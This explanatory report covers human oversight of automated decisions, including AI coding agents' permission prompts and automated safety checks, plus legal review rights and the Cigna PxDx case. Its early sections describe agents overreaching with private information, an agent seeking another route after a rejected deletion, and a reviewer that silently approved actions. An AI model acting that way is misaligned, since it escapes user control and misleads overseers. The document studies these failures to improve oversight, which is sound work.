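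Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals are poor evidence that a user wants an agent to stop asking, which matters to companies that want their agents to learn from past approvals. Someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times may have been tired or late. They also suggest letting users say whether a rejection applies to one action or to the whole approach. A programmer who refuses to let the agent delete a table, for example, probably doesn't want it to look for another way to remove the same records.

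Users of current products often have little choice in how they review an agent's actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. In one chatbot, an automated reviewer sometimes approved actions under a setting called "Needs approval" without telling the user. Someone who relied on that setting would wrongly think she had reviewed every action. These products change quickly, so that behaviour may no longer occur.

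### Fewer and larger decisions

One response is to ask people for fewer, more important decisions. The programmer could approve the agent's plan before the agent starts work, when she can judge whether the plan fits what she wants. She would read one page instead of a hundred commands, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people are willing to send plans back.

She gives up control over the individual steps. A plan to "remove old test records" sounds sensible, and the mistake about the database appears only in the command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Anthropic didn't put a dangerous step into a plan, so its 39% figure doesn't measure how many such steps people would catch. The office could reduce the risk by requiring the plan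 to list every database and outside service the agent will change, and requiring a new approval for anything not on the list.

The programmer could also review the work at the end. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can also inspect and undo the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

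This works only for actions that the user can reverse. A user can't take back an email or undo an agent's reading of a password, so the experimental system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. The final review can also be long, and a tired programmer may accept 200 changes as carelessly as she would have approved 200 commands. An early mistake can also spoil all the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm some intermediate steps rather than wait until the end.

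Narrower advance rules could be more useful. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach involving private information without stopping any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know which requests would come, and a total ban may have seemed too drastic. Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover and how often they would be asked for approval. The agent could also propose a specific rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one colleague. But narrow rules take longer to write and won't cover every situation.

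For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short veto window, which gives little protection once the user has stopped paying attention.

### Automated checks with people for the exceptions

The programmer could instead leave routine decisions to an automated check and deal only with what it stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later, also go ahead. A language model checks everything else. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then takes longer to review anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow something dangerous.

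When the check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The user is the best person to say whether she agreed, which is a reason to send her the doubtful cases.

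Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and every blocked action goes to a person for review. At those rates, she would receive about 48 requests, eight of them dangerous. She should reject one request in six, compared with one in a thousand if she reviewed every action, so she would have a much better reason to read each one. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

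People may not read the exceptions carefully either. The automated check in Yan's experiment referred every case of overreach to participants for approval, and they approved 46% of them. Auto mode protects people partly by blocking the action instead of only drawing attention to it.

An organisation that relies on such a check also has to trust it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, warns that people may struggle to understand and verify AI systems' oversight of other AI systems. The organisation can test the check on known cases, but new kinds of mistake may not resemble them. An automated check also cannot replace a human reviewer where the law requires one.

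### Keeping the reviewer able to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents gradually get worse at it. Good reviewers need to know the work well and understand what the agent is doing, but they gain that knowledge by doing the work, which the agent now does for them. As the agent becomes more reliable, reviewers step in less often, so they get the least practice when the remaining failures are rare and difficult. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

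This is a different problem from the fall in Anthropic's experiment. Testers who lost concentration after 50 prompts might have recovered after a break, but a programmer who hasn't changed a database herself for two years may fail to recognise a dangerous command even when she is rested.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approvals could make agents harder to supervise. If a company counts each approval as a success when it trains its next agent, that agent may write confident plans that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would approve more of those plans, and their approvals would reinforce the training.

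They propose six groups of remedies. They acknowledge that people may dislike added friction and that monitoring is a form of surveillance. The other drawbacks in the table follow from the remedies.

| Remedy | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's | Speed, and some users' goodwill |
| Choice of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all the changes together | The chance to stop a mistake at once |
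| Monitoring | The organisation tracks whether review times fall | Privacy; reviewers may also work to the measure |
| Training and practice | The reviewer regularly does the task without AI | Some of the output the agent would have produced |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Staff time |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work | The knowledge of someone closer to the task |

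Some of these remedies conflict. Approving a plan works best when the reviewer is the person who requested the work, because she knows what she asked for, but she also wants the work finished. A colleague would be under less pressure to approve it, but might not realise that "old test records" should never include payslips.

Mitchell and colleagues don't test their argument. Their evidence for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, people's own reports and early studies of AI use, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays. None of this shows how quickly a programmer who supervises agents would lose her skill, or whether one day a week without them would preserve it.

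Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a real difference, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced users may learn which requests matter, as the practitioners who look harder at deletions seem to have done. Another objection is that better-trained agents will eventually need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet built such agents, and that current rules and safety frameworks still require oversight.

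The benefits office can organise the back-pay job without settling this. The programmer could let the agent read files and run tests without asking, approve a plan that names the test database, and leave most other steps to an automated check. Any change to the live database should still need her approval, since Anthropic doesn't consider its auto mode a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The approval request should include the database's name, the number of records affected and whether the office has a backup. She might then answer three requests instead of a hundred, and she will answer them better if she has recently changed the live database by hand.

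## When the affected person asks for a review

The person affected by a decision can also start a review. Suppose the caseworker approves the stop in the back-pay case without opening the file, and the claimant finds on Friday that the office hasn't paid her. She knows where the extra €1,000 came from, so she can spot the mistake more easily than anyone at the office. But she has to ask the office for a review and wait for its answer.

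### Involvement before a decision, intervention after it

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the British regulator's draft guidance, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement comes before a decision and determines whether it counts as solely automated. If a solely automated decision has significant effects, the person affected can then ask for human intervention, and someone with the power to change the result must review the case.

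Article 22C of the British version of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now sets out the right to human review alongside the rights to make representations and to contest the result. A claimant who writes "that was back pay, here is my payslip, please pay me" is probably using all three at once.

The right applies only if the decision was solely automated, which the claimant can't easily find out. If the office believes its caseworker's click was meaningful involvement, it may tell the claimant that Article 22C doesn't apply, and she has no way of knowing that the caseworker never opened the file. An office can avoid this problem by giving everyone who asks the same review, however it made the original decision.

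Random spot checks don't satisfy the right, because the affected person has to be able to start the review herself. If the office re-examines 5% of its stops each week, it will probably miss hers. Even if it picks her file, she will have had no chance to send the payslip.

### What the reviewer has to examine

Under the draft guidance, the reviewer should have access to all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and should consider any evidence the person sends. This is clearer than the ICO's criteria for involvement, which leave some doubt about whether a caseworker has to look beyond the two earnings figures. Once the claimant sends her payslip, the reviewer has to consider it.

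However, she will only send it if she knows what went wrong. The ICO therefore expects the organisation to explain the individual decision and the factors behind it, not just repeat the general description in its privacy notice. A letter that mentioned only "undeclared income" wouldn't help her much. If the letter said instead that she had declared €400 and her employer had reported €1,400, she could probably work out the cause at once.

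The ICO expects much the same training, authority and record-keeping for a review as it does for human involvement before a decision. The draft doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the caseworker who approved the stop, but the office would do better to choose a colleague, who has no earlier approval to defend.

### One month, or three

British organisations must respond without undue delay and within one month. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets out in a new Article 12A how to count that month. An organisation may extend it by two further months if the person's requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell her so and give its reasons within the first month.

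For example, if the office receives the claimant's request on 3 March, it must respond by 3 April, or by 3 June if it extends the period. The one-month period starts on the day the request arrives, even at a weekend, as the ICO's *Time limits for responding to data protection rights requests* explains. If the office reasonably needs proof of her identity and receives it on 17 March, the period runs from that day to 17 April.

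Public holidays can also move the deadline. In 2026, 3 April was Good Friday, so the office would have had until Tuesday 7 April. According to Mishcon de Reya's *DSAR time limits, and an extra Bank Holiday* (2026), a holiday in any part of the UK counts. When Scotland got an extra bank holiday on 15 June, English organisations also gained a day to answer requests they had received between 13 and 15 May.

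The office can't use hundreds of requests from other claimants as a reason to extend the period, since Article 12A counts only requests made by the same person. It also shouldn't treat the month as its normal response time. If a reviewer can check the payslip in ten minutes, leaving the request until the thirtieth day is hard to reconcile with the duty to avoid undue delay.

Article 12(3) of the EU's GDPR sets the same one-month limit, which can be extended by two months. But the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. If a national law authorises the benefits office to stop payments automatically, the claimant has to look to that law for her safeguards.

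### Two weeks for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives faster reviews to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It covers decisions that an automated system has "taken or supported", so a courier can ask for a review without first showing that nobody meaningfully considered her case. Article 10(5) also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate her account.

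Under Article 11, the platform must give the affected person written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. If the person asks for a review, the platform has two weeks from receiving the request to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must also correct the decision within two weeks of adopting it, or compensate the person if correction isn't possible.

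These two deadlines can conflict. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends a courier on 1 June and she asks for a review on 10 June. The platform has until 24 June to reply, but on the plain wording it should have corrected the suspension by 15 June. If it takes the full two weeks to investigate, it will discover its mistake too late to meet the correction deadline. National laws could make this clearer, for example by requiring correction within a few days of the review.

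Most countries haven't passed those laws. The news site EUobserver found that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) and 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) both report this finding, and 444 adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive.

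In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted only three of the four, leaving out Lithuania, and reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, but this doesn't help a suspended courier in the meantime. An EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into national law, so for now a courier in Germany would have to rely on the GDPR and existing national rules.

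### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users of online platforms challenge decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Under Article 20, they have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

Article 20 does not set a deadline in days for answering a complaint. Platforms must handle complaints "in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. If a complaint shows that the original decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

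That probably requires less than a full human review of each complaint. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems over two years, or about 226,000 a day. Reviewing a day's appeals at one minute each would take more than 3,700 staff hours.

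A user whose complaint fails can go to an out-of-court settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, decides in the user's favour if the platform doesn't provide the disputed content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) calls these rulings "default decisions" and reports that platforms fail to provide the content in the vast majority of account suspension cases.

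But a platform that loses may face few consequences, because the DSA doesn't let these bodies impose a binding solution. A user can win by default and remain locked out of her account. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that the centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had taken harmful content down after it decided they should. In the rest, platforms rejected its decisions or didn't respond, and the content usually stayed online. The centre still lacks consistent data on how often platforms carry out its decisions, so it can't tell how many users get their accounts back.

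### Appeals in the United States

A California business doesn't have to offer an opt-out from automated decisions if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, as the National Law Review explains. The business must meet further conditions to qualify.

An applicant for a flat can avoid the automated decision if she is allowed to opt out. If she can only appeal, she may have to challenge an automated refusal, perhaps after the landlord has let the flat to somebody else. California businesses usually have 45 days to answer a privacy request and can extend this to 90. The same limit probably applies to appeals.

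American health insurance has stricter rules, which apply whether or not software made the decision. Federal rules for most private plans generally give an insurer 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment the patient hasn't yet had, and 60 days if the patient has already had it. In urgent cases, the insurer has 72 hours.

The rules also protect patients who are in the middle of treatment. Suppose an insurer has approved 30 days of rehabilitation, and its software then proposes to end coverage after 14. The insurer must warn the patient early enough for her to appeal and get a decision before coverage ends, and must keep covering the treatment in the meantime. A patient who asks for a new treatment doesn't get this protection, so she may have to go without the treatment while she waits for a decision.

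### Whether the decision stands in the meantime

Except for ongoing medical treatment, none of these review rights automatically suspends the decision.

| Regime | Time to answer | Effect of the decision during review | If the deadline passes | Interim relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | One month, or three | Continues | Complaint to the organisation, then the ICO; or a court claim | From a court |
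| EU GDPR, Articles 12(3) and 22(3) | One month, or three | Continues | Complaint to the regulator; or a court claim | From a national court |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Two weeks | Continues | Dispute resolution and compensation; possible fines | Depends on national law |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | No fixed number of days | Continues | Out-of-court body or court; possible fines | From a national court |
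| California's human appeal | Probably 45 days, or 90 | Appears to continue | Complaint to the regulator; the business may owe an opt-out | Privacy law gives the person no claim of her own |
| US private health plans | 72 hours if urgent; otherwise usually 30 or 60 days | Ongoing approved treatment stays covered; other refusals continue | The patient can usually go to external review or court | Fast external review in urgent cases |

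An unanswered request therefore usually leaves the automated decision in force. Suppose the British claimant asked for a review on 3 March 2026 and had heard nothing by 7 April. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* tells people to complain to the organisation before complaining to the regulator, and its template letter asks for a full response within one calendar month. If she sent that letter on 8 April, she might wait until 8 May before complaining to the ICO. By then she would have spent over two months without the payment, and neither her request nor her complaint would have restored it.

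The organisation may eventually be fined. The Platform Work Directive uses the GDPR's upper limit for fines of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the DSA, fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Fines give organisations a reason to answer on time, but the money goes to public funds rather than to the claimant.

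She could ask a court to order payment until it decides the case. She would normally need to show an arguable case and an urgent need, and she might have to find a lawyer while she has no income. Article 18 of the GDPR would probably not help her, though using it might cost less than going to court. It lets people restrict the use of their data while an organisation checks its accuracy, but her data is accurate. The employer did pay her €1,400, and the mistake lies in what the office concluded from that.

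Other areas of law sometimes go further. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that authorities must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. British ministers could introduce a similar rule for automated decisions without a new Act of Parliament, because Article 22D lets them make regulations that add safeguards and specify how and when organisations must provide them.

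### How often reviews change decisions

The largest figures on review outcomes come from online platforms. Of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the DSA, platforms reversed 30%. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which uses reports from very large platforms, finds that they reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The higher rate doesn't show that platforms are making more mistakes, because it includes partial reversals and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the complaints.

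Users do better still at out-of-court bodies. The European Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* cites 84.4% across all concluded proceedings, but this probably includes many default decisions, which go in the user's favour without the body seeing the content. Appeals Centre Europe made over 7,000 default decisions and 3,000 after seeing the content. Even if it had sided with the platform in all 3,000, users would have won 70% of its cases.

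A reviewer may also rightly reverse a decision that was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. For example, the reviewer may restore the claimant's payment after she sends a document that the office had no way of obtaining.

A more basic problem is that people choose whether to ask for a review. Suppose an office stops 1,000 payments and receives 50 requests, and its reviewers decide all 50 correctly. The table shows two offices with the same appeal figures.

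| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong stops | 100 | 400 |
| Requests from people whose stop was wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Requests from people whose stop was right | 10 | 10 |
| Share of requests that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all stops that were wrong | 10% | 40% |

Office B makes four times as many mistakes, but the claimants it wrongs are less likely to ask for a review. Perhaps its letters are harder to understand, or more of its claimants have moved. From the 50 requests alone, either office could conclude only that at least 40 of its 1,000 stops were wrong and at least 10 were right, which puts its error rate anywhere from 4% to 99%.

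A low success rate for review requests wouldn't prove that the system is accurate. The reviewers might be approving the original decisions without reading the new evidence, or people with good cases might have given up before asking for a review.

Successful requests are more useful for finding out what went wrong. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. If 30 of the 40 successful requests involved back pay, the office could search its other stopped payments for back pay and restore them without waiting for those claimants to write. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform that finds it has infringed a worker's rights must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

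Because wronged people are more likely to ask for a review, the benefits office also has a good reason to resume payments while it reviews a request. Suppose again that leaving a wrong stop in place does 100 units of harm and paying somebody who isn't entitled does 2. If 80% of those who ask are right, keeping the stop in force during the review does an average of 80 units of harm per request, and resuming payment does 0.4.

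If requesting a review restarted payment, more people would probably request one, including some who know that the stop was correct. But even if all 1,000 claimants at Office A did so, and only 10% of the requests were justified, keeping payments stopped would cost an average of 10, compared with 1.8 for resuming them. The balance could be different for a driver whom a platform has suspended after a passenger reported an assault. Letting him drive during the review could endanger other passengers, so the platform should keep him suspended and complete the review within hours.

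## How to check that review works

Successful appeals reveal some of the cases in which the benefits office wrongly stopped payments, but not the ones that nobody contests. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes an extreme case. According to a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, patients who appealed against denials linked to an algorithm won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The "90% error rate" quoted online therefore covers only a tiny share of the denials. An organisation that wants to know how many mistakes its reviewers miss has to look for them itself rather than rely on appeals.

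### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose two caseworkers each review the same 1,000 proposed stops, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects exactly those 30. Reviewer B rejects 30 at random without opening any files. Both have an override rate of 3%, but on average only 0.9 of Reviewer B's 30 rejections will be correct, because only 3% of the proposals are wrong.

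| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong stops caught | 30 | 0.9 on average |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% on average |
| Correct stops rejected | 0 | 29.1 on average |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these reviewers apart. A minimum rate wouldn't help, because Reviewer B already meets it, and it could push careful caseworkers to reject correct stops.

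The override rate also changes for reasons unrelated to how carefully reviewers work. If the supplier adds a field for back pay and the number of wrong proposals falls from 30 to 10, Reviewer A's rate drops to 1% even though she works exactly as before. Managers can also lower the rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the algorithm, aimed in 2023 to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so they had a reason to follow the projection even when they thought it was wrong.

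Rereading a sample of the rejections would expose Reviewer B, because nearly all of hers are mistakes. It would miss a caseworker who rejects only the three most obvious errors and lets 27 wrong stops through, because all three of her rejections are right. To find her, the office needs to know which recommendations were wrong so that it can calculate her catch rate, the share of those she rejected.

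### Placing known errors in the queue

The office can measure the catch rate by placing seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows to be wrong, among the real cases. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Their software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that the weapon was fictional.

The most useful seeds copy mistakes the system has made, which the office can find in successful appeals and in past files it has re-examined. Two experienced caseworkers should agree on the right answer to each seed beforehand, because an ambiguous file could make a reasonable decision count as a miss. The seeds should also vary in difficulty. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught far more swapped digits than mistakes about the rules, so an office that seeded only swapped digits would overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

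A caseworker who rejects every proposed stop will catch every seeded error. For each seeded error, the office should therefore add a similar file in which the proposed stop is correct. For example, the file could have the same earnings figures as the back-pay case, but a payslip showing €1,000 of overtime worked this month. Someone who reads the payslips will reject the stop in the back-pay case and approve the one in the overtime case. To test for errors of omission, the office also needs files with a problem the system hasn't flagged, such as an underpaid housing supplement.

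Nobody should lose a payment because a caseworker fails a test. The office can build its test files from closed files, changing the names, dates and reference numbers, and set its payment software to ignore any approval of them. Approvals likewise had no effect in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents. The office should check that this block works before the first test. It should also replace the employer's phone number with a colleague's, because a caseworker checking the file may otherwise call a real payroll department.

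Tests take a little time away from real claimants. Reviewing five files with seeded errors and five matching correct files each week, at five minutes per file, would use 50 minutes of the office's 25 hours.

### What 45 out of 60 means

After 12 weeks, the office has placed 60 seeded errors. If caseworkers caught 45, the catch rate is 75%, but a different 60 files would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson method gives a range for the underlying rate:

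(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.75), n is the number of seeds (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.735 plus or minus 0.107, or about 63% to 84%. The office can't tell from this test whether its caseworkers miss a sixth of such errors or more than a third. It would need nearly 300 seeds to estimate the share caught to within about 5 percentage points.

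A simpler formula that leaves out the z² terms fails when reviewers catch everything. For 60 out of 60, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson method gives 94% to 100%.

The overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the office used 20 seeds of each of three types.

| Seeded error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings belong to another person | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
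| Earnings belong to another month | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Earnings include back pay | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

If back pay accounts for 80% of the system's real mistakes and the other two types for 10% each, caseworkers catch only about half of the real mistakes (0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 95% + 0.1 × 90%). The 75% figure applies only to the mix of errors that the office chose.

Small tests are even less reliable for comparing individuals. If each of six caseworkers gets ten seeds, one who catches nine has an interval of 60% to 98%, and one who catches seven has an interval of 40% to 89%. A manager who disciplined the second caseworker might be punishing bad luck. The formula also assumes independent results, so the true uncertainty is greater if one person answered most of the seeds.

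Seeds that expire unanswered should be reported separately in the results. Suppose the office had placed 70 seeds, of which caseworkers caught 45, missed 15 and left ten unanswered. Counting those ten as caught would give a catch rate of 79%, and counting them as missed would give 64%. If silence counts as non-approval, the default would have protected the claimants in those ten files, but no caseworker noticed anything wrong.

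### Tests that people recognise and errors they don't expect

Caseworkers should know that the office tests them, since secret monitoring could damage their trust and may be unlawful. But they shouldn't be able to tell which files are tests. They will soon recognise a seeded file if it contains no old letters or its reference number is out of sequence. If caseworkers spend eight minutes on seeded files and four on similar real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the tests, and the catch rate is higher than it would be on real files.

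The result also depends on how often errors appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a similar difference in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. The rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference, because radiologists may also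 take more care in a special session.

By contrast, Gur and others (2003) varied the share of chest images with an abnormality from 28% down to 2% and found no significant change in how well readers told normal images from abnormal ones. These findings may be compatible, because when errors are rare, people may see just as well but want stronger evidence before they object, which leads to more misses and fewer false alarms.

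All of these tasks involved looking at images, so the numbers may not apply to payslips. Still, the office should measure its catch rate by spreading the seeds thinly through the ordinary queue, not on a training day when half of the files are wrong. A training day may still be useful as practice. Wolfe and others found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

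Seeds test only for mistakes that somebody at the office has thought of. To find others, an auditor has to re-examine a random sample of real approvals. Suppose that over ten weeks caseworkers reject 240 wrong stops and approve 2,490 others. The auditor re-examines 249 of the approvals and finds that six were wrong, which suggests about 60 wrong approvals in total. The estimated catch rate is then 240 out of 300, or 80%. Because the sample contains only six mistakes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. The audit also takes 62 hours, at 15 minutes a file. But it covers the system's real mistakes, and caseworkers can't recognise it as a test because it takes place after they have decided.

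### Review time and the Cigna case

Very short review times are the easiest sign of rubber-stamping to spot. The best-known example comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the procedure a doctor bills for with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If they don't match, the system passes the claim to one of Cigna's own doctors, called medical directors, to sign the denial.

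In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. If doctors signed the denials in batches, nobody looked at the claims one by one, so the average doesn't measure reading time.

The number of denials is stronger evidence than the average. According to ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had spent 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each. An auditor can do this calculation for any reviewer without timing data. The result depends on the count being right, and Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

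Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software, not AI or an algorithm, and that it speeds up payments to doctors. The company uses it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had them, so a denial doesn't prevent care. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. The 94% covers claims that software paid without a medical director's review, so it doesn't show how often medical directors disagreed with a proposed denial.

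Cigna has a point about time, because comparing two codes doesn't take long, but some mistakes don't show up in the codes. In ProPublica's report, a doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test for a patient with bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the patient's medical record and found the test justified. A medical director could have compared the codes for an hour and still denied the claim, because the reason for the test was in that record.

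Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this promise, but the court rejected the idea that an algorithm can make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also found that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim can't even oversee the algorithm.

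At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says it isn't, and that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That list doesn't mention the patient's medical record. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

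The court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. It also removed three of the six named patients, because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their claims and they offered no evidence in reply. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed another, leaving two. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs until 15 March to reply. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

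Measuring review time can also make reviews worse. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who said her bosses threatened her job if she didn't work faster. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient instead of the baby. Day's correction avoided an almost certain denial, but the time she spent on it would count against her on a scorecard that measures speed.

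The office should therefore use review times only to choose which files to audit, and keep them out of performance targets.

### What to log

A useful log lets an auditor reconstruct what a caseworker knew when she decided.

| What to record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When the system raised the request, and when the caseworker opened and decided it | Whether delays come from the queue or from the review | She may have left the file open over lunch |
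| Which documents she viewed | Whether she opened the payslip | She may have opened it without understanding it |
| Her decision and her reason | Whether she considered the back pay | She may paste the same sentence into every file |
| The recommendation and data on her screen | Whether she decided reasonably on the evidence she had | A copy of the data doesn't show what she noticed |
| Expired requests, by hour and by reviewer | Gaps in staffing, or one person with too many files | Someone with more requests will usually have more expiries |

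The log should also record whether the reviewer approved requests one at a time or in a batch. If the reviewer approves 50 with one click, software that divides the total time equally among them will record 50 review times that were never measured.

Breaking down expired requests by time and reviewer shows where to look for the cause. If 45 of last month's 60 expired requests arrived after 3 p.m. on a Friday, the office should change its response windows or its shifts. If 45 were assigned to one caseworker, she may have been ill. The office should compare rates rather than counts, since 20 expired requests out of 400 is a better record than 10 out of 50.

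The office can learn much more from the log by combining it with the seeded errors. If caseworkers caught 12 of the 25 seeds they decided in under two minutes and 33 of the 35 that took longer, the office should audit the fast approvals of real stops. The difference wouldn't prove that more time would have helped, since a caseworker who doesn't know the rule on back pay may finish quickly for that reason. The ICO found managers who reviewed some job applicants properly and barely looked at others, so the office should also compare times for each type of case.

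The office should tell caseworkers what it records, limit who can see individual results, and delete the click-by-click data after the audit.

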